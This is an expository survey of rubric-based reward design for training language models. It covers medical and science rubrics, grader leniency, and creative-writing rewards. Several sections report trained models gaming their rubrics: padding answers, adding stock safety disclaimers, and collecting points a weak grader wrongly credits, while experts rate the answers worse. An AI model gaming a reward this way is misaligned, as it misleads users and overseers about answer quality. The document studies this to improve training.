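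HealthBench deducts 10 points if an answer never tells the clinician to call for help. Like other penalties for missing content, this deduction works as credit for including it. An empty answer scores −10 ÷ 25, or −0.40, on the four criteria for the haemophilia patient. The deduction also separates late instructions from missing ones, which the matching positive criterion doesn't do alone. An answer gains 10 points if the instruction comes early, gets nothing if it comes late, and loses 10 if it never comes.

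Many pitfalls in Gunjal and colleagues' rubrics may also amount to credit for what a response includes. Their prompt for medical rubrics requires each pitfall to begin with "Does not mention" or "Recommends", the first of which describes an omission. One sample rubric, about a patient with dangerously acidic blood, gives 4 points for explaining that doctors correct the acidity only partly at first, to avoid complications from overcorrection. A pitfall then deducts 1 point for not mentioning the risks of overcorrection, which mostly repeats the positive item.

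This could help explain why Gunjal and colleagues' trained model scored 37.2% on HealthBench whether or not the rubrics used to train it included pitfalls. They suggest that a model writing a rubric can't easily anticipate the mistakes that matter. Pitfalls that repeat positive items would also add little, however well the model chose them. *Eat Your Precision* (2026) proposes giving heavier weights to items about what to avoid, but that will only help if the items actually describe faults.

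An item's wording can reverse its effect. One sample science rubric has a pitfall item, worth −1 point, worded so that the answer "must not" treat boric acid like an ionic compound. A judge who reads this literally will mark a correct answer as meeting the item, and a formula that sums the signed points will then deduct one. The item works as intended only if its weight is made positive, as in Gunjal and colleagues' training.

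Studies that count the two kinds of item don't always classify them the same way. Mahmoud and colleagues estimate that 76.1% of the weight in HealthBench rewards the presence of something and 22.5% the absence of a fault. But they put checks of correctness in the second group, which would probably include an item such as "gives the correct dose", even though an empty answer fails it.

A lenient judge can also give credit for content that an answer lacks. Fan and Yoon took 1,000 answers that had received credit for a criterion and had GPT-5.5 delete the content that the criterion required, leaving general remarks in place. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82.0% of the cases where it had credited the full answer, and GPT-5.4-mini did so in 69.8%. When GPT-5.5 deleted general remarks instead, the figures were 93.1% and 95.0%. The judges evidently detected some of the missing content, but they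 still credited most answers without it, so their credit is weak evidence that an answer meets the criterion.

### Separating excellent answers from good ones

Two answers that meet every item in a rubric get the same score, even if one is better. Zhang and colleagues argue that scoring mistakes near the top of the scale harm training most, and they propose a way to make rubrics better at telling high-scoring answers apart.

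The argument starts from a known formula for the best possible result of training when the reward includes a penalty for drifting from the starting model. Training multiplies the probability of each answer by a factor proportional to exp(r ÷ β), where r is the answer's reward and β is the size of the penalty. Suppose the starting model's answers are spread evenly between rewards of 0 and 1, and β is 0.1. After training, the top tenth of those answers makes up about 63% of what the model writes, and the bottom half less than 1%. A scorer therefore does almost no harm by confusing terrible answers with poor ones, but it affects most of the output if it confuses excellent answers with good ones.

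Zhang and colleagues calculated how a scorer's ranking errors affect training. If the scorer reverses the order of the best answers, quality collapses as training moves the model further from its starting point. But if it ranks only the top 10% correctly and misjudges the rest, quality soon comes close to the best possible. The theorem assumes that the wrong scores are spread as evenly as the right ones, so it covers answers in the wrong order but not ties. A tie at the top is presumably less harmful than a reversal, because it only leaves training with no signal for improving the model.

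To break such ties, the researchers had GPT-4.1 write a rubric for each prompt, with item weights from 1 to 3. They then showed it two answers and asked it to add or rewrite criteria so that the rubric could distinguish between them. In the repeated version, they scored all the available answers with the current rubric in each round and used the two highest-scoring answers for the next comparison.

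In one example, two answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro about a girl with a life-threatening blood clot behind the eye both scored 18 out of 20 under the first rubric. The revised rubric added credit for urgent imaging and for noting that other nerves may be affected, and the scores became 25 and 22 out of 27. As printed, only the losing answer explains how the infection could have spread from the tear sac, and the revised rubric gives no separate credit for that. The method can break a tie, but the winner depends on which differences GPT-4.1 treats as important.

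Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Base on five sets of rubrics. The "good" pairs of answers came from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the "great" pairs from the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the diverse pairs from 16 leading models. The win rates are against Qwen3-8B, a finished model of the same size, with GPT-4.1 as the judge. The last column shows how often the rubric's scores matched GPT-4.1's choice between two stronger answers.

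| Rubric | Win rate, general prompts | Win rate, health | HealthBench score | Agreement on stronger answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written from the prompt alone | 31.3% | 21.7% | 30.0% | 40.3% |
| Refined with one good pair | 33.5% | 22.4% | 29.1% | 42.2% |
| Refined with one great pair | 36.8% | 26.5% | 31.6% | 45.8% |
| Refined with four great pairs | 38.7% | 31.4% | 33.5% | 49.2% |
| Refined with four great, diverse pairs | 39.7% | 34.4% | 35.1% | 47.9% |

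Better pairs of answers produced better models on all three measures. The cleanest comparison is between one good pair and one great pair, since only the source of the answers changed. In longer training runs, models trained on the simpler rubrics soon peaked and then got worse, while those trained on the most refined rubrics kept their performance until late in training.

GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the results. The researchers used the same model for both so that disagreements between writer and judge would not obscure the effect of the pairs. This makes the win rates less independent than the HealthBench scores, so the HealthBench gain of about five points over the first rubric is stronger evidence.

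Agreement on the stronger answers stayed below 50% even for the best rubrics. This was worse than guessing only because Zhang and colleagues counted every tie as a mistake. On answers from the weaker starting model, agreement rose from 66.2% with the first rubric to 69.8% with the last. The diverse pairs gave better training results than the other great pairs despite slightly lower agreement on the stronger answers, so accuracy on those answers can't fully explain the training results.

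During training, Guan and colleagues' method discards added criteria that all of the model's current answers satisfy, and has the model write new ones that distinguish between its answers. This keeps the rubric useful as the model improves, without requiring better answers from other models.

Zhang and colleagues' rubrics distinguish excellent answers mostly by their more complete and explicit content. The most common kind of revision (16.7%) required the answer to state or justify something explicitly, while 11.7% shifted the focus from superficial to substantive qualities. They also excluded creative writing and other open-ended requests from their hand-picked general prompts, because they wanted questions for which one answer was objectively better.

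## What happens when models are trained on rubrics that mostly award points

Zhang and colleagues' rubrics mostly credit complete and explicit content. A model trained on rubrics like these learns to include more. Three studies from 2026 found that such training can make medical answers worse. The extra content earns points, but judges who don't see the rubric prefer the answers the model wrote before training.

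### A higher score for a worse answer

Mahmoud and colleagues at Scale AI trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 12,500 medical and 19,800 science questions, each with its own model-written rubric. Every item in these rubrics had a positive weight. For each subject, they trained once with a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B.

Three leading models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) then compared the trained model's medical answers with the original model's. In the run with the stronger grader, they preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when they had the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they didn't. They also rated the answers from 1 to 7 without the rubric. The changes in the table come from unrounded ratings.

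| Quality | Before training | After training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters, and only completeness improved.

A weak grader made the problem worse, because the model also learned to collect points it hadn't earned. With GPT-4o-mini as the grader in medicine, all three leading models rejected 39% of newly credited items early in training and 65% by the end. With the stronger grader, the figure stayed between 15% and 21%. Both graders erred by accepting half of a two-part requirement, treating something implied as stated, or checking only that the answer was on the right topic.

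In both subjects, overall quality fell less than half as much with the stronger grader as with the weaker one. But even in the best case, science with the stronger grader, judges without a rubric preferred the trained model to the original in only 37.6% of comparisons.

### Little to lose by adding more

Mahmoud and colleagues think the remaining problem lies in what the rubrics reward. They had a language model classify nearly 13,000 rubric items from the medical run. Presence criteria, which an answer meets by containing something, made up 90.2% of the weight, compared with 8.6% for absence criteria, which it meets by avoiding a fault, including checks that the content is correct. Criteria that call for a specific statement, such as a particular fact about blood volume in pregnancy, alone made up about half of the weight.

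A rubric writer can list what a good answer should contain but not every way it could go wrong. For the essay on the declining harbour town, a rubric might award points for mentioning the herring trade, the railway and the closure of the cannery. It is much less likely to have an item against inventing a shipwreck or spending three paragraphs on the biology of herring.

Absence criteria carried so little weight that failing them had little effect on the model's score. During training, the share of presence criteria it met, measured by weight, rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, which added about 13 points out of 100 to its score. The share of absence criteria it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%, which lowered its score by less than 0.2 points. If it had failed every absence criterion, it would have lost about 4.4 points, far fewer than the 13 it gained. The largest gain was on safety disclaimers, from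 25.6% to 60.4%. A model can meet many of these criteria by adding a standard sentence about seeing a doctor.

The researchers describe this evidence as correlational. They didn't rebalance the rubrics and retrain, they ran each setting only once, and they used models as judges. Those models agreed reasonably well with medical and science experts on whether an answer met a single criterion, but nobody checked whether experts preferred the same answers overall.

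The trained model's answers to HealthBench questions also got worse, though overall quality fell by only 0.24 points. Mahmoud and colleagues consider the smaller effect consistent with HealthBench's more balanced rubrics. But the model wasn't trained on those rubrics, so they can't have shaped its answers. A simpler explanation is that its answers lengthened less on these questions, to 3,444 characters.

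Two later studies make the reliance on a single training run less worrying, at least for medicine. *Eat Your Precision* used the same starting model and the same collection of medical rubrics with a different grader. The trained model won only 3.1% of comparisons with the original model, and its answers averaged 9,195 characters. When asked whether allergies cause coughing, it answered, signed off with "Stay well! Qwen", and then began a more detailed version of the same answer, repeating this several times.

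*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* trained Qwen3-4B three times with different random seeds. The model's average HealthBench score rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on a separate set of criteria that physicians had agreed on, which were not used in training, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. One of these criteria is whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly instead of burying it. Told "My baby has a fever", one trained model wrote nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case.

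### Do the judges simply prefer short answers?

In Mahmoud and colleagues' study, the judges' instructions favored concise, accurate answers. Conciseness was one of the five qualities the judges rated before giving an overall score. The prompt also told them to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer.

The scale for factual correctness also put long answers at a disadvantage. Judges gave 7 to an answer with no false claims and 1 to an answer with five or more, whatever its length. As the model met more presence criteria on a question, its answers tended to contain more false claims (a correlation of 0.20), but not a larger share of false claims (−0.01). Part of the fall in factual correctness therefore probably reflects longer answers rather than a higher rate of false claims, though a patient may well be worse off with five false claims than with two.

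Judges can also disagree about whether extra material is worth reading. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* gave two judges pairs of anonymous answers and asked them to consider usefulness, relevance, fit to the user and unnecessary length. The table shows how often each judge preferred the untrained model, excluding ties and inconsistent decisions.

| Subject | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GPT-5.6-luna |
|---|---|---|
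| Medicine | 65.7% | 93.6% |
| Science | 1.2% | 90.3% |
| Dialogue | 24.3% | 44.9% |
| Writing | 0.0% | 1.4% |

In science, the two judges reached opposite conclusions. DeepSeek-V4-Pro nearly always preferred the trained model's answers, although in a separate check it found repetition or needless material in almost all the answers it preferred. It evidently gave more weight to completeness than to concision.

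The evidence that training made answers worse is therefore strongest in medicine, where both judges preferred the untrained model and the physicians' criteria support the same conclusion. None of the three studies had patients or physicians compare the finished answers.

### Making unnecessary sentences costly

As next steps, Mahmoud and colleagues suggested changing the weights, adding criteria about faults, and updating the rubrics during training. *Eat Your Precision* tried a version of each as a comparison for its own method, and none helped much.

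Its own method scores an answer on coverage and precision. Coverage, the usual reward, is the weighted share of rubric criteria that the answer meets. Precision is the share of the answer's sentences that are both factually correct and necessary.

To identify the necessary sentences, a grader model matches each criterion the answer meets to the sentences that meet it. The sentences matched to a criterion split one point of credit equally, so if three sentences say the same thing, each gets a third of a point. A sentence that meets several criteria gets credit for each. The grader then sets a threshold for the answer, and any sentence with less credit counts as unnecessary. Padding and repetition therefore lower precision even if they are true.

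The reward is the harmonic mean of the two measures, as in F1@K, but with coverage in place of recall. The harmonic mean stays low if either measure is low. The table compares it with a simple average for three invented answers. "Useful" sentences are both necessary and correct.

| Answer | Coverage | Precision | Simple average | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two sentences, both useful | 20% | 100% | 60% | 33% |
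| Ten sentences, six useful | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Twenty sentences, seven useful | 70% | 35% | 52.5% | 47% |

Coverage alone would favour the longest answer. With a simple average, a safe two-sentence answer ties with a much more informative one. The harmonic mean puts the middle answer first. Training with a simple average had roughly the expected effect, as coverage fell from 32.5% to 26.2% while precision rose only from 53.2% to 55.3%.

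The next table compares the rewards on medical questions. GPT-5.4 judged the answers without the rubric, using the instructions from Mahmoud and colleagues' study.

| Reward | Coverage | Precision | Characters | Wins against original model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 22.6% | 46.6% | 2,432 | – |
| Standard coverage | 35.7% | 25.5% | 9,195 | 3.1% |
| Heavier weights on absence criteria | 36.4% | 24.2% | 9,106 | 8.5% |
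| Two general criteria added | 37.6% | 27.6% | 8,457 | 4.3% |
| New criteria added during training | 38.7% | 26.8% | 8,736 | 10.6% |
| Overall preference | 27.5% | 47.5% | 3,584 | 65.4% |
| Coverage and precision | 32.5% | 53.2% | 3,533 | 68.0% |

(The abstract gives the improvement as 10.6% to 68.0%, but 10.6% belongs to the method that adds criteria during training. The standard reward won only 3.1%.)

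Heavier weights on absence criteria barely changed the answers, which suggests that the imbalance was not just a matter of penalties being too small. A larger penalty affects only the faults a rubric lists, and most of these rubrics probably had no item penalizing an extra page of loosely relevant advice.

The two general criteria did cover padding and false claims, by requiring every part of the answer to be necessary and every claim to be correct. But once an answer has failed them, further faults don't lower its score, which is also a weakness of Wang and colleagues' all-or-nothing accuracy score. Precision avoids this because each bad sentence lowers it.

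The model trained with the precision reward wrote answers about 45% longer than the original model's, and the judge rated them less concise, 4.49 against 5.58. The judge still preferred them in 68% of comparisons, mostly because they were more complete and safer. This suggests that the judge was not simply favoring short answers, since it would then have chosen the original model's.

The exact win rates, however, depend heavily on the judge's prompt. *Eat Your Precision* repeated some comparisons with a different prompt. One variant of its method, which used precision criteria written before training, won 20.7% of comparisons under the first prompt and 88.6% under the second. The researchers left the standard reward out of this check because it had done very badly, so we don't know whether a more lenient prompt would have reversed that result too.

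Results in science were less dramatic. A version with more weight on coverage won 61.5% of comparisons, against 38.6% for the standard reward, and its coverage was only one point lower.

The definition of a necessary sentence is a serious limitation for essays, because a sentence gets credit only if it helps to meet a criterion in the rubric. If the rubric for the harbour essay doesn't mention the bank failure, a paragraph explaining it counts as unnecessary and lowers the score. The method removes padding partly by discouraging anything the rubric's writer didn't think of, which can include the essay's best idea.

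### Criteria that must hold together

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* argues that the main cause is the way rubrics add up points, not the lack of penalties. The points for each criterion depend on its weight, not on how hard it is to meet, so a model can miss the one decision that matters and make up the points with easy additions. For example, a reminder to stay hydrated can be worth as much as the correct decision about whether a patient needs emergency care.

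The proposed method, ProRubric, sorts a rubric's criteria into two to five groups that follow the stages of a medical consultation, such as ruling out emergencies, investigating, and deciding what the patient should do. A group earns its points only if the answer meets all of its criteria. Each group also has a failure clause, which names an error, such as delaying urgent care, that forfeits the group's points even if the answer meets every criterion.

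Suppose a group has four criteria worth 1 point each. Meeting one of them always earns 1 point if the points are simply added up. If the group is scored all or nothing, meeting that criterion earns 4 points if the answer also meets the other three, and nothing otherwise. If the model has an independent 50% chance of meeting each of the other three, the expected gain is 4 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5 points. The model therefore gains most by finishing a group that is nearly complete.

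The researchers checked these incentives before any training. They edited the untrained model's answers to 300 medical cases and recorded the average change in reward on a 100-point scale.

| Edit | Sum of criteria | Original criteria in groups | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name a relevant item without analysing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
| Recommend a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
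| Delete the key advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |
| Reword without changing the meaning | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 |

When the reward was the sum of the rubric points, deleting the key advice changed the reward no more than rewording did. An answer could score higher after losing its most important sentence if it also named one extra condition.

They then trained Qwen3-4B on different versions of the reward, three times each. "Coverage" in this table is the HealthBench score.

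| Training reward | Physicians' criteria | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Sum of criteria | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Sum, with revised weights | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Sum, with a lower length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Original criteria in groups | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| One holistic rating against the whole rubric | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric without failure clauses | 34.5 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |

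Grouping the original criteria, without rewording them, recovered 8.9 of the 28.1 points lost on the physicians' criteria. Revising the weights recovered nothing, even though the researchers tripled the weight of critical criteria and deducted points for needless tests. *Scoring Higher* and *Eat Your Precision* thus agree that changing the weights does little if the reward still adds up separate items.

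Shortening the answers didn't solve the problem either. The lower limit made them 42% shorter, but at 6,800 characters they were still more than twice as long as the untrained model's, so this was only a partial test. Better evidence comes from a version of ProRubric that gave partial credit for each group. Its answers were almost as long as those from the model trained on the sum, yet they scored 36.3 on the physicians' criteria.

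The evidence that the failure clauses help is weak. Removing them lowered the score by 2.3 points, which is within the variation between training runs. The test removed only sentences with explicit failure wording, so it may understate the clauses' effect. A failure clause voids only its own group, so an answer that delays urgent care can still earn full points for its advice on investigations and follow-up.

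Grouping also doesn't explain most of the damage. ProRubric's answers averaged 9,800 characters, and its score of 36.8 is still far below the untrained model's 54.1. Mahmoud and colleagues' explanation is compatible with the grouping one and could account for part of what remains, since answers can still gain points within the groups by adding content, and the groups still don't list every fault.

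Another experiment supports the idea that balance matters too. The researchers added a single criterion to every rubric, requiring the answer to address the question, stay in scope and suit the person asking. This raised the score on the physicians' criteria from 26.0 to 34.2 with the ordinary sum and from 36.8 to 43.1 with ProRubric. They don't count it as part of their method because it covers nearly the same things as the physicians' criteria. The new criterion weighed between a fifth and a half as much as the whole original rubric, which may be why it had a larger effect than the two general criteria in *Eat Your Precision*.

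DeepSeek-V4-Pro both wrote the groups and judged the results. That probably matters little here, because groups written by another model gave nearly the same score, and the holistic rating used no groups. How much the method helps depends on the subject. In science, grouping the original criteria helped only slightly, and ProRubric's rewritten descriptions helped more.

### Adding credit to a deduction scheme

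In a translation scheme with occasional kudos, nearly all of the points depend on avoiding faults, unlike in rubrics that mostly award points. Whether adding credit turns the scheme into such a rubric depends on how much credit a writer can earn and what that credit can offset.

Suppose an essay loses 5 points for each major error and gains 1 for each relevant fact. A model adds three paragraphs with four new facts each, and two of the paragraphs also contain a major error. It gains 12 points and loses 10, so its score rises by 2. If credit were capped at 3 points, as in the ATA exam, the score would fall by at least 7. If a paragraph with a major error earned no credit, the model would gain 4 points and lose 10. Both rules still reward relevant facts, but they remove the incentive to offset errors by adding content.

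Neither rule covers additions that are true but useless. If all twelve facts were correct but irrelevant, a scorer would have to notice that they weren't worth including. Deducting points for every sentence outside the rubric would penalize them, but it would also penalize the unexpected paragraph about the bank. Someone who reads the whole essay can, at least in principle, distinguish that paragraph from the irrelevant facts.

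Whole-answer judgements did nearly as well as the specialised methods in both studies that proposed remedies. In *Eat Your Precision*, the model trained on overall preference won almost as many comparisons as the one trained for precision. But it covered less of the rubric, and its training closely resembled the final test. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, a single holistic rating matched ProRubric on both measures. The judge still used the rubric but could choose how heavily to weigh a missed emergency against a page of sensible advice.

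## Creative writing: blandness as an error and originality as a reward

A medical rubric can list the decisions a good answer has to get right, but nobody can write such a list for a short story, and a story without mistakes may still be dull. Some researchers still subtract points for faults but count blandness as one of them. Others ask directly whether a text is original.

### Seven faults in AI prose

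*Can AI writing be salvaged?* (Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu, 2024) bases its list of faults on professional writers' edits. The researchers had GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1-70B write 1,057 paragraphs of fiction and creative non-fiction, each about 200 words long. They derived the writing tasks from published paragraphs, mostly fiction in *The New Yorker*, and told the models to avoid clichés. Eight writers edited a first batch of 200 paragraphs and described each problem in their own words. The researchers then merged the resulting labels, about 50 in all, into seven categories.

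| Fault | What the writers objected to |
|---|---|
| Cliché | Phrases or images that have lost their force through overuse |
| Unnecessary exposition | Stating what the reader can already infer |
| Purple prose | Ornate language that says little |
| Poor sentence structure | Run-on sentences and missing transitions |
| Lack of specificity and detail | Generalities where the reader needs something concrete |
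| Awkward word choice | Ill-fitting words, unclear pronouns, clumsy phrasing |
| Tense inconsistency | Unintended shifts between past and present |

Eighteen writers edited the full set and made 8,035 edits, about eight per paragraph. Awkward wording accounted for 28% of them, sentence structure for 20%, unnecessary exposition for 18% and clichés for 17%. The other three categories, including lack of specificity, made up the remaining 17%.

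Twelve of the writers then ranked three versions of each of 200 paragraphs: the model's draft, another writer's edit, and the model's own edit. They put the writer's edit first 65% of the time and the unedited draft last 60% of the time. The model's edits usually came in between. So the seven faults matter to readers with this training, although these readers had also learned the list. The ranking didn't include the published paragraphs the tasks came from, so it doesn't show how close the edited versions came to good human writing.

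### Cutting a dull sentence or replacing it

A writer can remove a fault by cutting it or by inventing something better, and the writers in this study did both. In one draft, a pause in a conversation offers relief from "the unsaid words that floated between them". The writer who edited the draft replaced this vague phrase with what the character hadn't told the others, which was that her boyfriend was black. This gave the scene a conflict it had lacked.

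The models' edits mostly simplified the text. A travel piece by one of the models ended with a "kaleidoscope of experiences" and the "vibrant tapestry that is Los Angeles". The model's edit replaced this with "you'll have a new appreciation for the city's diversity", which removes the cliché but could describe any large city. Another edit turned an overwrought comparison into "a familiar dish with a surprising twist", which is itself a cliché.

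Models were worst at adding detail. In one story, a character is kept awake by a noise, and her irritation turns into "a strange, disconnected calm". The writer explained the change by adding that the noise meant someone else was awake too, while the model described the noise as "almost hypnotic, lulling her into a trance-like state". The models' edits ranked equally well on average whether a writer or a model had picked out the passages to fix, so finding the faults was not the main difficulty.

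Including blandness in a list of errors changes the incentives. If a vague sentence loses 1 point and an error loses 5, a specific sentence scores better on average than a vague one as long as it has less than a 20% chance of containing an error.

But a writer still loses no points by leaving the sentence out. The list therefore discourages vague filler but gives no credit for the boyfriend or the neighbour who is also awake. An inventive writer can produce an original paragraph by removing every listed fault, but a merely unobjectionable one would score just as well.

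The writers' ratings also support this. After editing each paragraph, they rated the original draft and their edited version from 1 to 10. Higher-rated drafts had received fewer edits for clichés and awkward phrasing, but about as many for lack of specificity as lower-rated ones. Counting missing details would therefore have done little to distinguish good paragraphs from poor ones, perhaps because a writer can think of something to add to almost any paragraph. Even paragraphs rated 10 received 2.4 edits on average.

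### Learning a reward from the edits

The edits can also train a reward model without anyone adding up faults. *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu, 2025) trained models on an enlarged set of 1,282 paragraphs, each with its edited version and the writer's ratings of both. The models learned to predict which version was better, how good each version was, or both. The paper then tested them on 4,729 comparisons from five collections. The table shows how often four systems agreed with the human judges. Skywork is a general-purpose reward model, and Pangram is a detector of AI-written text.

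| Texts compared | Trained on edits | o3 | Skywork | Pangram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI text and human text | 99.8% | 67.7% | 90.3% | 100.0% |
| Stories by professionals and models | 80.6% | 85.4% | 68.1% | 72.6% |
| AI drafts and edited versions | 72.6% | 41.4% | 54.2% | 56.5% |
| Award-winning authors and student imitations | 67.3% | 67.5% | 34.0% | 47.3% |
| Model answers judged by the public | 51.0% | 59.6% | 55.8% | 48.4% |
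| Average | 74.3% | 64.3% | 60.5% | 65.0% |

The model trained on edits has the best average, but its lead depends on the first and third rows. The AI detector got a perfect score on the first row, so a system can do well there just by recognising machine prose. The paragraphs in the third row are the same kind as those in the training data. On the other three rows, OpenAI's o3 averaged 70.8% and the model trained on edits averaged 66.3%.

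A test with new texts is more encouraging. The researchers generated 20 edits for each of 100 drafts and had their reward model pick the best of each 20. Nine professional writers gave the chosen edit an average rank of 1.58 out of 3, compared with 2.09 for a randomly selected edit and 2.26 for the draft. Overall, experts agreed with the reward model's preferences 66% of the time. An individual expert agreed only 55% of the time when the model's two scores were within half a point of each other, but 80% of the time when they were more than three points apart. Picking from 20 candidates is much less likely to expose a reward model's weaknesses than training a model on its scores.

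The researchers saw that the reward model wasn't fully able to reward better human writing, because it had been trained only on AI paragraphs and repaired versions of them. They added 100 paragraphs by five award-winning authors, each with a score of 10, and 80 published paragraphs by creative writing students, each with a score of 7.5. After retraining, the reward model gave texts by award-winning authors a median score of 8.9. Texts that AI models wrote from a short prompt had medians between 4.8 and 6.6.

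The reward model needed these extra paragraphs, which is the clearest evidence here that learning to fix faults doesn't teach a model to recognise excellence. The results after retraining are harder to interpret because the researchers assigned the high scores themselves and the five authors also appear in the test collection. The reward model may partly have learned to recognise certain styles, or human prose in general.

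### What makes people call a text slop

Readers also complain of dull AI text outside fiction, and often call it "slop". In *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text*, Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2025) asked 19 people with backgrounds in fields such as writing, journalism, linguistics and philosophy to define the word, then sorted the answers into seven faults under three themes. Information utility covers low density (too little content for the length) and irrelevance. Information quality covers factual errors and bias. Style quality covers repetitive or formulaic structure, incoherence and unsuitable tone.

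Three professional copy-editors marked these faults in news articles and short answers to search queries. Before marking each text, they said whether it struck them as slop. The more faults they marked, the more likely they were to have called the text slop, with a correlation of 0.70 for news and 0.51 for the short answers.

The faults that mattered depended on the kind of text. In short answers, factual errors and poor structure predicted the label best. In news, low density, irrelevance, incoherence, tone and bias were significant predictors, but factual errors were not. An error count limited to facts and grammar would miss much of what bothered these readers in news. For example, all three readers marked as irrelevant a passage about how Roman physicians treated injured gladiators, even though it may have been accurate.

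This typology can penalise padding, which most medical rubrics failed to do. It has no category for originality. The initial list had codes for engagement and diversity, but neither is among the final seven. A short, accurate and well-organised article with nothing new in it would have no faults under this typology.

The copy-editors agreed fairly well on which passages were faulty but hardly at all on which texts were slop. Depending on the pair, between 64% and 80% of one editor's highlights overlapped with another's. For whole texts, their agreement ranged from −0.12 to 0.11 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the level expected by chance, and from 0.07 to 0.21 on AC1, a measure less sensitive to how common a label is.

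Automatic judges were no better. GPT-5 labeled 8% of the texts as slop, while the humans labeled about a third, and it agreed with them no more often than expected by chance.

### Testing a story for creativity

Scoring strengths directly is an older idea. In the Torrance Tests of Creative Thinking, from the 1960s, people do tasks such as thinking of unusual uses for an object. They are scored on fluency (how many ideas they have), flexibility (how varied the ideas are), originality (how unusual they are) and elaboration (how detailed they are).

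In *Art or Artifice?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and colleagues (2023) adapted these four dimensions to finished stories. Eight experts in creative writing helped devise 14 yes-or-no tests, and a story's score is the number it passes. A blank page should pass none of them, so a writer has to supply something to score, which a fault list does not require. Ten other experts judged 12 stories by professionals and 36 by ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude 1.3, with three experts per story.

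The professionals' stories passed 84.7% of the tests on average, or about 12 of the 14. The models' averages ranged from 9% for ChatGPT to 30% for Claude. These models are long out of date, but the human result is still useful. Even published stories usually failed a test or two, so the scheme had some room left to tell good stories apart.

In *Pron vs Prompt* (Marco, Gonzalo and colleagues, 2024), critics scored originality separately from appeal. The Argentine novelist Patricio Pron and GPT-4 each wrote synopses for 60 imaginary films, half with titles by Pron and half with titles by GPT-4. On a scale from 0 to 3, Pron averaged 1.70 for originality of style. GPT-4 averaged 0.63 in English and 0.36 in Spanish, with a different group of critics judging each language.

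GPT-4's style was 57% more original when it worked from Pron's titles instead of its own. A similar effect appeared in 2025, when the model trained on edits gave recent models a median score of about 7 if the prompt already contained detailed content. Some of what readers count as a strength in the writing therefore seems to come from the idea behind it, which fixing sentences won't supply.

### What a reward for novelty would favour

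Using originality as a reward requires a score that a computer can calculate for thousands of texts. One such score measures how much a text differs from others on the same subject. A diversity reward instead compares several of a model's answers to one prompt and favours those unlike the rest.

Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026), in *CLIN*, tested simple measures of this kind on 200 short literary texts in Persian, many only a sentence long. Their measure of originality combines how unusual a text is in general with how unusual it is for its topic. Together with similar measures of fluency and elaboration, it matched human ratings about as well as the best language model judge did, or better, at much lower cost.

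That is a good result for scoring existing texts, but training on such a measure would be riskier. In the human ratings, originality had a correlation of only 0.56 with attractiveness, so some original texts didn't appeal to readers. A model rewarded for novelty alone could also write things that nobody in the study had written. The table gives invented scores from 0 to 1 for three story openings.

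| Opening | Novelty | Quality | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The old harbour held many memories." | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.15 |
| "My uncle sold the harbour on a Tuesday and told nobody." | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.4 | 0.48 |
| "The harbour divided seven by its own spoon." | 1.0 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 0.10 |

If only novelty counts, the nonsense sentence ranks first. Adding a quality score to the novelty score puts the second opening first, but the nonsense sentence still ranks above the cliché. Multiplying the two scores, as OpenAI did with helpfulness and safety, puts the nonsense sentence last. Giving credit for every creative shift in a translation also risks rewarding novelty without quality.

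If four of a model's five answers share a good idea and the fifth has a poor one, a diversity reward gives the fifth extra points for being different. The reward may still be worthwhile if the model would otherwise tell the same story every time, but again something has to check the quality of the answers.

The result then depends on that quality score. If the scorer mainly detects mistakes, the reward will favour texts that are unusual and correct but not necessarily good. Rubrics refined on pairs of excellent answers might help, but the study that developed them excluded creative writing from its general prompts.

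### Can reward models judge texts without errors?

WritingPreferenceBench, a benchmark presented in *Beyond Correctness* (Ying, Li and colleagues, 2025), addresses the problem most directly. It has 1,800 pairs of texts by language models, 1,200 in English and 600 in Chinese, ranging from poems and fiction to speeches and product reviews. The researchers removed responses with serious errors and say they matched the pairs for correctness and length. Trained annotators scored each text from 0 to 3 for creative quality. A pair counted only if at least two of three annotators agreed on the better text and the scores were at least a point apart.

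Four of the reward models tested were sequence classifiers, the standard kind, which read a text and output a number. Three were generative and wrote out their reasoning before choosing. The table shows how often each model preferred the same text as the annotators. Guessing would give 50%.

| Reward model | Type | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| AceMath-7B | Classifier | 46.8% | 53.5% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | Classifier | 62.6% | 55.6% |
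| Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B | Classifier | 53.1% | 52.0% |
| Skywork-Gemma-2-27B | Classifier | 46.8% | 51.2% |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-7B | Generative | 56.8% | 50.3% |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-14B | Generative | 62.5% | 62.6% |
| RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B | Generative | 81.8% | 73.3% |

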